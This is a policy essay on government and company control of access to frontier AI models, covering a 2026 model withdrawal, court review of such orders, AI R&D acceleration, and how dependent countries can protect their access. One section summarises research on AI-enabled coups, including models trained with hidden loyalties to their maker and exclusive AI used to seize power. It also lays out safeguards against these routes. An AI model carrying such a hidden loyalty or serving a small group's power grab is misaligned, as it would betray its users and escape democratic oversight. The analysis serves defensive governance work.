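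The events of June gave them more reason for doubt. Besides issuing the directive to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer can decline such a request, but it knows the same government can take a model off the market in one evening.

Cooperating with the government did not give Anthropic much certainty either. The company had worked with it to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the directive came three days after the launch. A voluntary review lets officials examine a model early, but it doesn't stop them from changing their minds.

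The choice of partners may matter as much as the review. Anthropic picked Project Glasswing's first members itself, and the White House intervened only later. The order gives officials a regular role in choosing partners. This has advantages, since a government knows more than a developer about which power grids and hospitals most need protection. But a company left off the list cannot easily challenge the decision when the tests behind it are secret.

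### Should a judge have to agree?

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. After Fable's return, it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

Anthropic's more detailed answer became public by accident on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They also objected that the outside evaluators who test models would need no licence and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording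 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

If the court test had applied in June, Fable would probably have stayed online. The Commerce Department would have needed written evidence that a catastrophe was developing, and by then it had shown Anthropic only a bypass that, in Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing new.

But the word "imminent" sets a very high bar. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be catastrophic even if no one could show that an attack was near, and a judge who waited for signs of one could easily act too late. Anthropic would also benefit directly from a rule that makes its products hard to withdraw. A test based on the severity and likelihood of harm would cover the dangers that Anthropic itself cites to justify its filters.

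The objection that courts are too slow is weaker than it seems. Anthropic filed its California lawsuit on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction before the end of the month. Fable was offline for about as long. Courts can move even faster when the government asks for an emergency order.

The appeals court's majority deferred to the Pentagon on national security, and judges who did the same under a new law might approve almost any request to block a model. A new test would also achieve little if officials could avoid it by sending another export control letter, so the law would have to specify which power applies to a model already on sale.

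A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could have acted on the Friday evening in June, but would have had to put its evidence in writing the following week.

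## Could control of access become lasting political power?

Companies and governments have cut customers off, restored access in return for concessions, and reserved strong models for a few chosen users. Nobody has yet taken control of a country this way. The argument that somebody could has five steps, and there is much less evidence for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
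| A few companies and states hold inputs to AI that others need | Strong, especially for chips and chipmaking machines |
| They can refuse access, and sometimes do | Strong, with documented cases for companies and governments |
| A holder turns this leverage into power over politics | Some for the early stages, analogy for the rest |
| The holder's lead lasts long enough, or grows | Disputed |
| Elections, courts and rival states can no longer reverse the result | None |

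The risk becomes catastrophic at the last step, when control of access becomes lasting political power. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish disasters from which humanity could recover from those it could not, and they place a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the second group. A company that dominates its market for twenty years and then loses an antitrust case does not meet that standard, however much harm it does. The danger comes from people who use obedient AI to escape the limits on their own power, so it does not require an AI system that turns against its owner.

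### Profit that buys its own protection

A dominant firm can use its profits to buy political influence, then use that influence to protect its profits. The economist Luigi Zingales calls this loop a Medici vicious circle, after the Florentine banking family. An AI company could do this by securing rules that only it can afford to follow, or contracts that make the state depend on it.

Political influence is cheap compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, about 0.2 percent of the $2.4 billion of chips it later sold to China in a single quarter. If the lobbying raised the chance of keeping a market that size by one percentage point, it was worth $24 million in expected sales every quarter. It is unclear how much the lobbying achieved, because the White House also opposed the bill.

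But buying influence over one bill is much less than controlling a government, and the events of 2026 mostly suggest that the government has more power over the companies than they have over it. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best product off the market in an evening. While under political pressure, Nvidia stopped shipping chips it was allowed to sell. The companies also get in each other's way. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, yet Amazon's researchers wrote the report that set off the action against it. A circle of companies like this is more dangerous when one is much richer than the rest, or when they all want the same thing from the state.

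### A small group with AI that nobody else has

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough of either can stop them by refusing. AI that could do this work would remove the need to persuade anyone, and Davidson and colleagues argue that a very small group could then stage a coup even in an established democracy.

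"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that later run an army's robots or a ministry's computers. Or a few insiders could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and breaking into computers.

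Exclusive use matters because most of these abilities give a group less power when its opponents have them too. A model that finds software flaws can let its owner into a defence ministry's network, unless the ministry has a comparable model and finds the flaws first. Similarly, if the group uses AI to plan its strategy, a parliament, a court and a rival party with equally good advisers could work out the plan and try to block it. The group therefore needs a large gap between its AI and everyone else's, though it may need it for only a few months.

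Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each of these dangers. They say developers should write and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, test the models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also say governments should set principles for how officials may use AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

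Sharing access to a model does not remove a hidden loyalty, and could make the problem worse, because every body that adopts the compromised model extends its maker's reach. The advice to use several suppliers therefore matters as much as the advice to share access. The Pentagon has instead left itself with one fewer independent supplier by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Parts of this route already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models well ahead of their public ones, and only their own staff can use them. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such a model to gain political power, or that any current model could replace an army's personnel. Staff can also still check their employers by talking to the press, but a company that had automated most of its research would have far fewer people who could do that.

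### A state that can no longer refuse

Anton Leicht, who predicted in *Cut Off* that access would tighten, worries about countries that build no frontier models. Their companies and public services would come to depend on American models, while American competitors got each new model a few months earlier. In time, losing access would do so much damage that these countries' governments would have to give way on matters unrelated to AI, such as territory or military bases.

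Leicht also gives a reason this might not happen. If a new material takes 24 months to get from the laboratory to the production line, learning about it three months early makes little difference. The head start matters more if AI also speeds up factories and testing, or if the leader can make it last, for example by patenting what its AI discovers first.

A threat to cut off access is weaker when the target has a good alternative, as in the model of economic coercion by Clayton and colleagues. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best American models add 10 percent to a country's output, and open-weight models that are four months behind add 9 percent. Losing access to the American models would then cost the country 1 percent of output, and few governments would give up territory to avoid that. With no alternative, the cost would be 10 percent, and the government would find it much harder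 to refuse a demand.

Defence is different because an army has to be judged against its opponent. Four months may be plenty of time for an attacker with a better model to get into a network. A country that depended on foreign AI to protect its power grid might give in well before its economy suffered.

Almost all the evidence here concerns the ability to cut countries off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, but it asked no foreign government for anything in return. No one has yet documented a state giving up land, bases or a vote at the United Nations to keep access to a model.

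### Is the lead growing?

All three routes need a lead that doesn't disappear too soon. This shared premise deserves more scrutiny than any single route, as some invented probabilities show. Say there is a 30 percent chance that somebody gains a lasting lead and, if so, each route independently has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

0.3 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 8 percent

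Ruling out one route completely lowers this to about 6 percent. Halving the chance of a lasting lead lowers it to 4 percent.

The strongest evidence for a growing lead comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, at the company's invitation and without payment, and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this figure very uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

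The estimate relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it roughly guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

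Some of the AI used in AI research is not for sale. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A developer that keeps its best model to itself speeds up its own research without also speeding up its competitors'. If better models then produce still better ones, a small head start could grow.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A steady doubling would be much less dramatic, producing only two years of progress at the old rate each year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR saw no major obstacle that would slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's researchers had changed their minds about possible obstacles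 several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

Other reasons for caution are that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondhand summary, reports that METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic employees told METR that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even programmers who write code 12 times faster may still spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

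Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That may be a good safety reason, but it also means that knowledge of how to accelerate AI research is itself now held by a few people and unavailable to others.

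### Faster is not the same as further ahead

METR studied one company, and a company that doubles its speed gets further ahead only if its competitors don't double theirs. To illustrate how much this matters, we can measure progress in months at the old speed and consider a leader that is four months ahead when its speed doubles.

| What the rival does | Gap after a year, in months of old progress | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
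|---|---|---|
| Doubles its speed at the same moment | 4 | 2 months |
| Doubles its speed four months later | 8 | 4 months |
| Never speeds up | 16 | 16 months |

Most of these fears require a lead that the leader would get only if its rival never sped up. But if the rival speeds up four months after the leader does, the leader's models are twice as far ahead in ability, even though the lead in time is still four months. Readers of a headline about a "stable four-month gap" could therefore miss a growing advantage for whoever has the best model.

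Competitors seem to be keeping up so far. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and OpenAI is also working on an automated AI researcher. But Leicht expects open-weight developers to fall further behind, because they learn by studying the leading models and copying their outputs, and restricted access makes both harder.

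Revenue can widen a lead too, since it pays for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. By his figures, though, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the flywheel helped a challenger catch up with an established leader. Anthropic's growth has since slowed.

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that they mostly cover models the public can use. If every developer keeps its best model inside the company, nobody outside knows how far apart those models are. Two companies could sell nearly identical products while one of them had a much stronger model it hadn't released.

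Developers could also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported the idea. A slowdown would give governments time to prepare, but if every company slowed down equally, the leading company would stay ahead.

### How much do institutions slow things down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that a lead in AI turns so easily into a lead in anything else. They call AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations, not model capabilities, will set the pace of change. In their example, AI may find new drugs faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

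They are also sceptical that AI is close to running AI research. Models have improved rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This does not contradict METR, whose sources said that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers, since an assistant can double a team's speed without being able to replace it. But if AI research still needs people at every stage, it is less likely to put one developer far ahead of the others.

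Slow institutions protect against some of these routes better than others. A country takes years to rebuild its hospitals and factories around foreign models, and can change course along the way. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines has to buy, test and deploy them, and generals, legislators and suppliers can object at each stage. But a break-in at an election authority or a persuasion campaign run from a company's own servers needs nobody else's cooperation. Slowness also affects the defenders, because courts and parliaments adapt slowly too.

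Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no one could gain lasting political power through exclusive access to such models. But developers' recent restrictions make wide availability less certain than it was a year ago.

Reddy compares AI with Britain's undersea telegraph cables, a chokepoint that was powerful but temporary. When the First World War began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced its long-distance messages onto routes that Britain could read or block. The advantage faded as radio improved and other countries built their own lines. Britain's rivals had time to find these substitutes, but the rivals of a leader in AI may have much less time if AI research speeds up enough.

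### The case for keeping chokepoints

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the concentration of chip production is one of the few things that make AI possible to govern. Data and algorithms can be copied in seconds and are hard to trace, but compute depends on physical chips, which inspectors can count and governments can keep from particular buyers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Because so few companies make the best chips, a rule that binds those companies affects almost everyone.

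Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use control over the supply of chips: to see who is able to train dangerous models, to direct compute towards beneficial work, and to enforce limits on the rest. All three would be harder if there were hundreds of chipmakers. Even now, control is far from perfect, as the number of chips smuggled into China shows.

Wide access also increases the chance that somebody does something terrible. If each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of misusing or leaking it in a given year, and the holders act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

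1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of holders. For 5 holders this is about 5 percent, and for 500 it is more than 99 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains why many people who worry about engineered pathogens want few copies of such models to exist.

The formula leaves out how much damage each holder can do. The damage from a pathogen hardly depends on how many honest people have the same model, because their good intentions do not stop an infection. The damage from a coup depends heavily on how many others have the model. One of 500 holders cannot easily dominate the other 499, but a sole holder can dominate everyone else. People who want to restrict access are often worried about pathogens, while those who want to spread it are often worried about coups, and both groups are right about the danger they have in mind.

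The objection to Sastry and colleagues is that anyone else who gains control of a means of stopping dangerous AI can use it just as well. A government that can keep compute from terrorists can also keep it from a newspaper or an opposition party. The American administration that cited safety to close access to Fable had demanded months earlier that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Konwinski makes a similar point about the companies, writing that many of the people who run them are thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system." He adds that the internet stayed open because particular people chose open designs when large companies would have preferred closed ones.

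Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that badly designed controls on compute could centralise power, and they suggest exempting small-scale computing. One of their ideas is to require several parties to approve the riskiest training, much as nuclear weapons have codes that stop one person from launching them alone. This would keep the chokepoint but divide control of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly recommends sharing the strongest models among several independent bodies, a much smaller step than publishing them.

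Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects drastic controls in favor of resilience, meaning a society that can absorb attacks and accidents. It warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In that case, the paper argues, AI's downsides would probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The case for resilience is persuasive for cyberattacks, since better software and backups help no matter who attacks. For pathogens, resilience would require vaccines and protective equipment on a scale that few countries have prepared.

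### What would settle the argument?

Repeating METR's study at OpenAI and Google would help the most in judging whether one company could gain a lasting lead. If their research has sped up about as much as Anthropic's, no single company is pulling ahead. A lasting lead would be much more plausible if Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be unique, or if open-weight models fell from four months behind to a year or more. It would be less plausible if another company quickly took the lead.

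Whether developers keep selling access also matters. A company that needs customers has to keep them reasonably happy. One that stopped selling access to its best models and still kept growing would no longer face that restraint. By contrast, record profits and rising lobbying budgets are weak evidence of lasting political power, because any successful industry has both.

For countries, the clearest warning that control of AI access could become lasting political power would be a government giving way on an unrelated matter after a threat to its access. A government that refused, lost access and carried on without much harm would be good evidence against that. Within a country, the main test is whether officials and companies obey rulings they dislike. So far, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has stayed in the courts.

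The hardest thing to observe is the gap between what a company's leaders can use and what everyone else can use. Only someone with METR's level of access can measure it, and Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could read.

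## How can those who depend on a supplier protect their access?

Customers cannot stop a supplier from cutting them off, but they can prepare so that losing access does less damage, or offer something the supplier would not want to lose. Countries can do the same, and some researchers want them to build frontier models together. The table compares the main defences.

| Defence | What it protects | Rough cost | What still depends on someone else |
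|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Access to hosted models | Extra engineering and testing | One government may control all the suppliers |
| Downloaded open-weight models | A model that nobody can withdraw | The weights are often free, but the largest models need 64 or more AI chips | New versions and new chips |
| National computing capacity | The ability to run models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential government work | Imported chips |
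| Negotiated access | Use of the best foreign models | Sites, electricity, minerals and political concessions | The supplier's government |
| Joint frontier development | Models that the members control | About $500 billion over four years, by one estimate | Imported chips, and partners who might leave |

### Two suppliers and a spare

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. For work that matters to security, they also advise regularly testing the switch to a reserve model hosted in the organisation's own country. A withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would then make the service worse instead of ending it.

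A business that buys one model through two clouds still depends on one supplier. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic. Ordinary continuity plans had not covered this because they deal with a provider that breaks down, not one that stops service to obey the law.

Having several suppliers also gives less protection when one government can block them all. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each American supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing a customer in a given year, and there is a separate 2 percent chance that the US government blocks them all. With one supplier, the customer has a 6.9 percent chance of losing access. A second lowers this to 2.2 percent and a third to 2.0 percent, but no number of American suppliers can lower it below the 2 percent chance of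 a government block.

The right defence also depends on the danger. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, an essay written before the June directive, separates three dangers for countries that buy AI from abroad:

- **Higher prices.** A country can limit these by using software that lets it swap one model for another.
- **Shortages.** A supplier with too few chips may serve other customers first, and nobody can stockpile AI output as they would oil. Buying from data centres in several places helps.
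- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht recommends secure data centres for national security work and a somewhat weaker model from a dependable ally. Protecting the whole economy this way would mean paying for wartime infrastructure in peacetime.

The United States takes similar precautions itself. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the president told American national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

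### A model that nobody can switch off

A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines doesn't depend on a connection that the developer or the developer's government could cut.

The model does lose value compared with what others can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Kimi performed as well as before, but 29 days had passed without a better open model. If none appeared for another year, a country that relied on Kimi would be about 15 months behind.

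The same thing happens when a developer installs a closed model on a government's own machines. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a strategy for Australia, calls the model's weights "a depreciating asset" unless the government is also guaranteed updates.

Other measurements give longer lags than Raschka's. Epoch AI puts the overall lag at four months, and its *Open-weight models* also lists an October finding of six to seven months for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in a model's training data.

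A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what a model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July assessment by the British and American governments of an earlier model, Kimi K3. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

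Much security work doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first. An open-weight model can keep that work going, but it may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger model would find.

Running an open model is often harder than getting it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower.

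Many users therefore rent an open model from a cloud company, which brings back some of the risk they wanted to avoid. If that company stops serving them, they can move the same model to another host, which they could not do with a closed one. But an order to all hosts would still cut them off, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally and having enough chips to run them.

### Will there be another download?

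No developer has to release its next model openly. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta, once a leading publisher of open models, has not released the weights of its newest ones. Some licences have also become stricter. The Kimi K2.6 licence, for example, requires companies with very large revenue or more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name in any product that uses it. DeepSeek, however, has made its licence more permissive.

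In November, Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent and Moonshot did publish new models, but first reduced their hacking abilities. This makes the models less useful to criminals, and perhaps to defenders who want to test their own systems.

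China's government may add limits of its own. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes draft rules from October that would restrict exports of the core technology behind some large models, such as those that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data". The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports.

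*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs. The draft controls would therefore not restrict hosted access, which a supplier can end at any time, but would require a licence for some transfers of weights, which nobody can take back. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

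Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as Beijing showing that it could stop the flow of open models, not as a decision to stop it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that China had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In one July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

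Several countries have a lot at stake in that decision. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on one from DeepSeek, with some funding from Japan's national AI programme. The developers of Singapore's flagship model used Qwen. Both teams can keep the versions they have, but they may need a different base model if later versions are closed.

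Even if China keeps publishing its models, they may fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months if American developers succeed in stopping distillation. Chinese developers have also had fewer chips to rent since Washington tightened its rules in November.

American companies could fill part of the gap. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, though by Raschka's measure it was about six months behind the best closed models. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others signed a statement supporting open weights. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help, because everyone who runs their own model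 needs chips. Cloud companies can make money by renting out machines to run open models, even when they earn nothing from the models.

The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials that week. If the United States restricted foreign open models as well as its own closed ones, it could control both of a dependent country's options. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries not to assume that any particular open model will stay available.

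Open models help hold down prices even for companies that never use them. Alderson compares them to generic medicines, which have the same effect on the price of branded ones. Hosted open models generally cost less than a tenth as much per token as frontier models, so a frontier developer that suddenly raised its prices fivefold would lose many customers.

### Computing power at home

A country that wants to run models without a foreign cloud needs its own data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more.

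Training a frontier model is far more expensive. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

The European Union wants something in between. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres called gigafactories. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven of them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that governments would provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and that the EU hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. This total of €30 billion is about 5 percent of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

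The gigafactories will also run on imported chips. Japan has the same problem. Noetra, its national project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud providers may still rely on an American chipmaker.

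But depending on a chipmaker is less dangerous than depending on a cloud provider, because Europe could keep using the chips it already owned if the US government stopped Nvidia's exports.

That advantage disappears if a foreign cloud company runs the data centre. Amazon will run Australia's new cloud for top-secret government data, which should open in 2027. Merchant notes that there is no alternative at that level of secrecy. The machines will be in Australia, but the US government can give orders to the company that operates them.

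Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that smaller countries cannot avoid depending on American and Chinese technology but can gain more control over how they use it. The paper offers four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. These strategies are hard to combine. For example, the United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States and got a framework agreement for a huge AI campus, but had to accept limits on its cooperation with China, which made hedging harder.

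### Trading sites and power for access

Merchant's strategy for Australia starts from the view that the country cannot become self-sufficient and should negotiate the terms of its dependence, an approach the report calls "managed dependence". Australia would seek access to the same models that Americans can use in the United States, and reliable American computing capacity in Australia for sensitive work.

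Merchant proposes that Australia make separate agreements with the US government, the model developers and the cloud companies. The US government would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. Developers would promise timely releases and treat Australian customers no worse than American ones. Cloud companies would commit to capacity, continuity and prices in return for land, electricity and planning approval.

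In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht similarly recommends long-term agreements between governments and developers that would cover government access and set conditions for private customers. Merchant gives more detail on what a country could offer in return.

An asset gives its owner bargaining power only if it is essential, hard to replace and scarce. Merchant finds that ordinary data centre sites in Australia are not scarce enough. American cloud companies have committed about $16.5 billion to Australia, but also $36 billion to India and $18 billion to Japan. Hosting the data centres that train new American models could be worth more. Training requires a lot of land and power, and the host would need the US government's trust, which Australia has as a close military and intelligence ally. Merchant also suggests a second gallium plant, because the United States wants supplies from outside China.

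Australia has signed a memorandum with Anthropic that, according to Merchant, covers safety research, economic data and infrastructure forecasts. Britain's memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI go further by committing each company to deploying AI in government, but they don't cover the wider British market.

### Could the supplier still walk away?

A cloud company that has built a data centre in Australia cannot move it, so leaving the country would be costly. But the company could withdraw a single model and keep using the building to serve other customers. A promise of continuous service would have to cover the model as well as the machines, and the model often belongs to a different company.

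Merchant hopes these ties would also restrain the US government. Suppose it expects to gain 10 from a restriction and lose 4 from the harm to its relationship with Australia, so it goes ahead. If American companies trained their models in Australia, the loss might rise to 12, and the government would hold back.

This works only if officials consider Australia at all, and they may not. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the weekend of the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) writes that Washington had not seriously considered the effects on allies. Valuable data centres and minerals can deter deliberate pressure, but they do little against a rushed decision about something else.

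An exemption agreed in advance would help more, because it would apply even if US officials overlooked Australia when restricting access. Merchant points to a precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which allowed defence trade without individual licences. It could later revoke a similar exemption for AI models, but it would have to do so deliberately.

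A contract with a company gives weaker protection. Anthropic's contracts with foreign customers would not have allowed it to keep serving them in June, and those customers usually had no claim against it. Merchant writes that contracts and Australian law would give Australia ways to resist an American order to a cloud company operating there, but no guarantee of success. A contract can still be useful if it requires notice, help with moving to another supplier, or a copy of the model on machines that the developer cannot reach. The Pentagon has such a copy of Claude. A foreign government would probably need Washington's permission to get one, and each new version would require another transfer.

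Agreements between governments can also fail. The United States suspended a technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues, so Merchant wants Australia's deal to include a clause keeping it separate from such issues. But an administration willing to ignore an agreement could ignore that clause too.

Satellite navigation shows that allies may put little trust in such promises. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and could still deny access to it in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems at tens of billions of dollars. Frontier AI would be much more expensive to copy.

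### Pax Silica

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a collective initiative with its partners to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had at first objected.

Brookings thinks Pax Silica can help its members withstand Chinese pressure, especially over minerals and chips. The initiative is less useful against pressure from the United States, which leads it and shapes it around its own rivalry with China.

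Pax Silica membership may also limit a country's other options. In August, Reuters reported that a draft State Department letter said countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new AI organisation led by China, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea to build their own models. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

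### Building models together

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), written by seven research institutes, proposes that medium-sized economies, which it calls AI bridge powers, pool their computing power, researchers and data. It argues that they could then build competitive frontier models. By its figures, the EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The researcher count overstates the available talent because it includes people who have moved to American companies.

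Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, one of the seven institutes, develops the idea in *Access is Not Safety* with Andersson Lipcsey, who also worked on the blueprint. They suggest starting with a few countries that contribute different things. Sweden, for example, could provide low-carbon electricity and researchers.

No single site in Europe has enough electricity for the largest training runs. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. Distributed training would not give Europe more chips, and Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States.

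Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue for a partnership mainly on safety grounds, though they admit that it would not automatically be more careful. In July, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. A country that only buys access has no say in how developers train and test their models, but a member of a partnership would.

### What a serious attempt would cost

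In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht wrote that medium-sized countries were extremely unlikely to build frontier models and should import them. In *The Moonshot*, written after the Fable shutdown, Leicht took the option of building them much more seriously, reasoning that if the best models bring a decisive advantage and nobody can rely on Washington, a country needs access to a frontier model that no foreign government controls.

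Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. Another $65 billion would go to staff, and $80 billion to keeping the support of voters and industries, for example through energy subsidies. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after launch. Leicht warns that the figures are rough guesses.

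Washington could stop the project by blocking the chips. Leicht proposes that the members counter this by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. But Leicht expects the founders to be the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably take part. Most of the leverage would then have to come from ASML's machines, though Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology.

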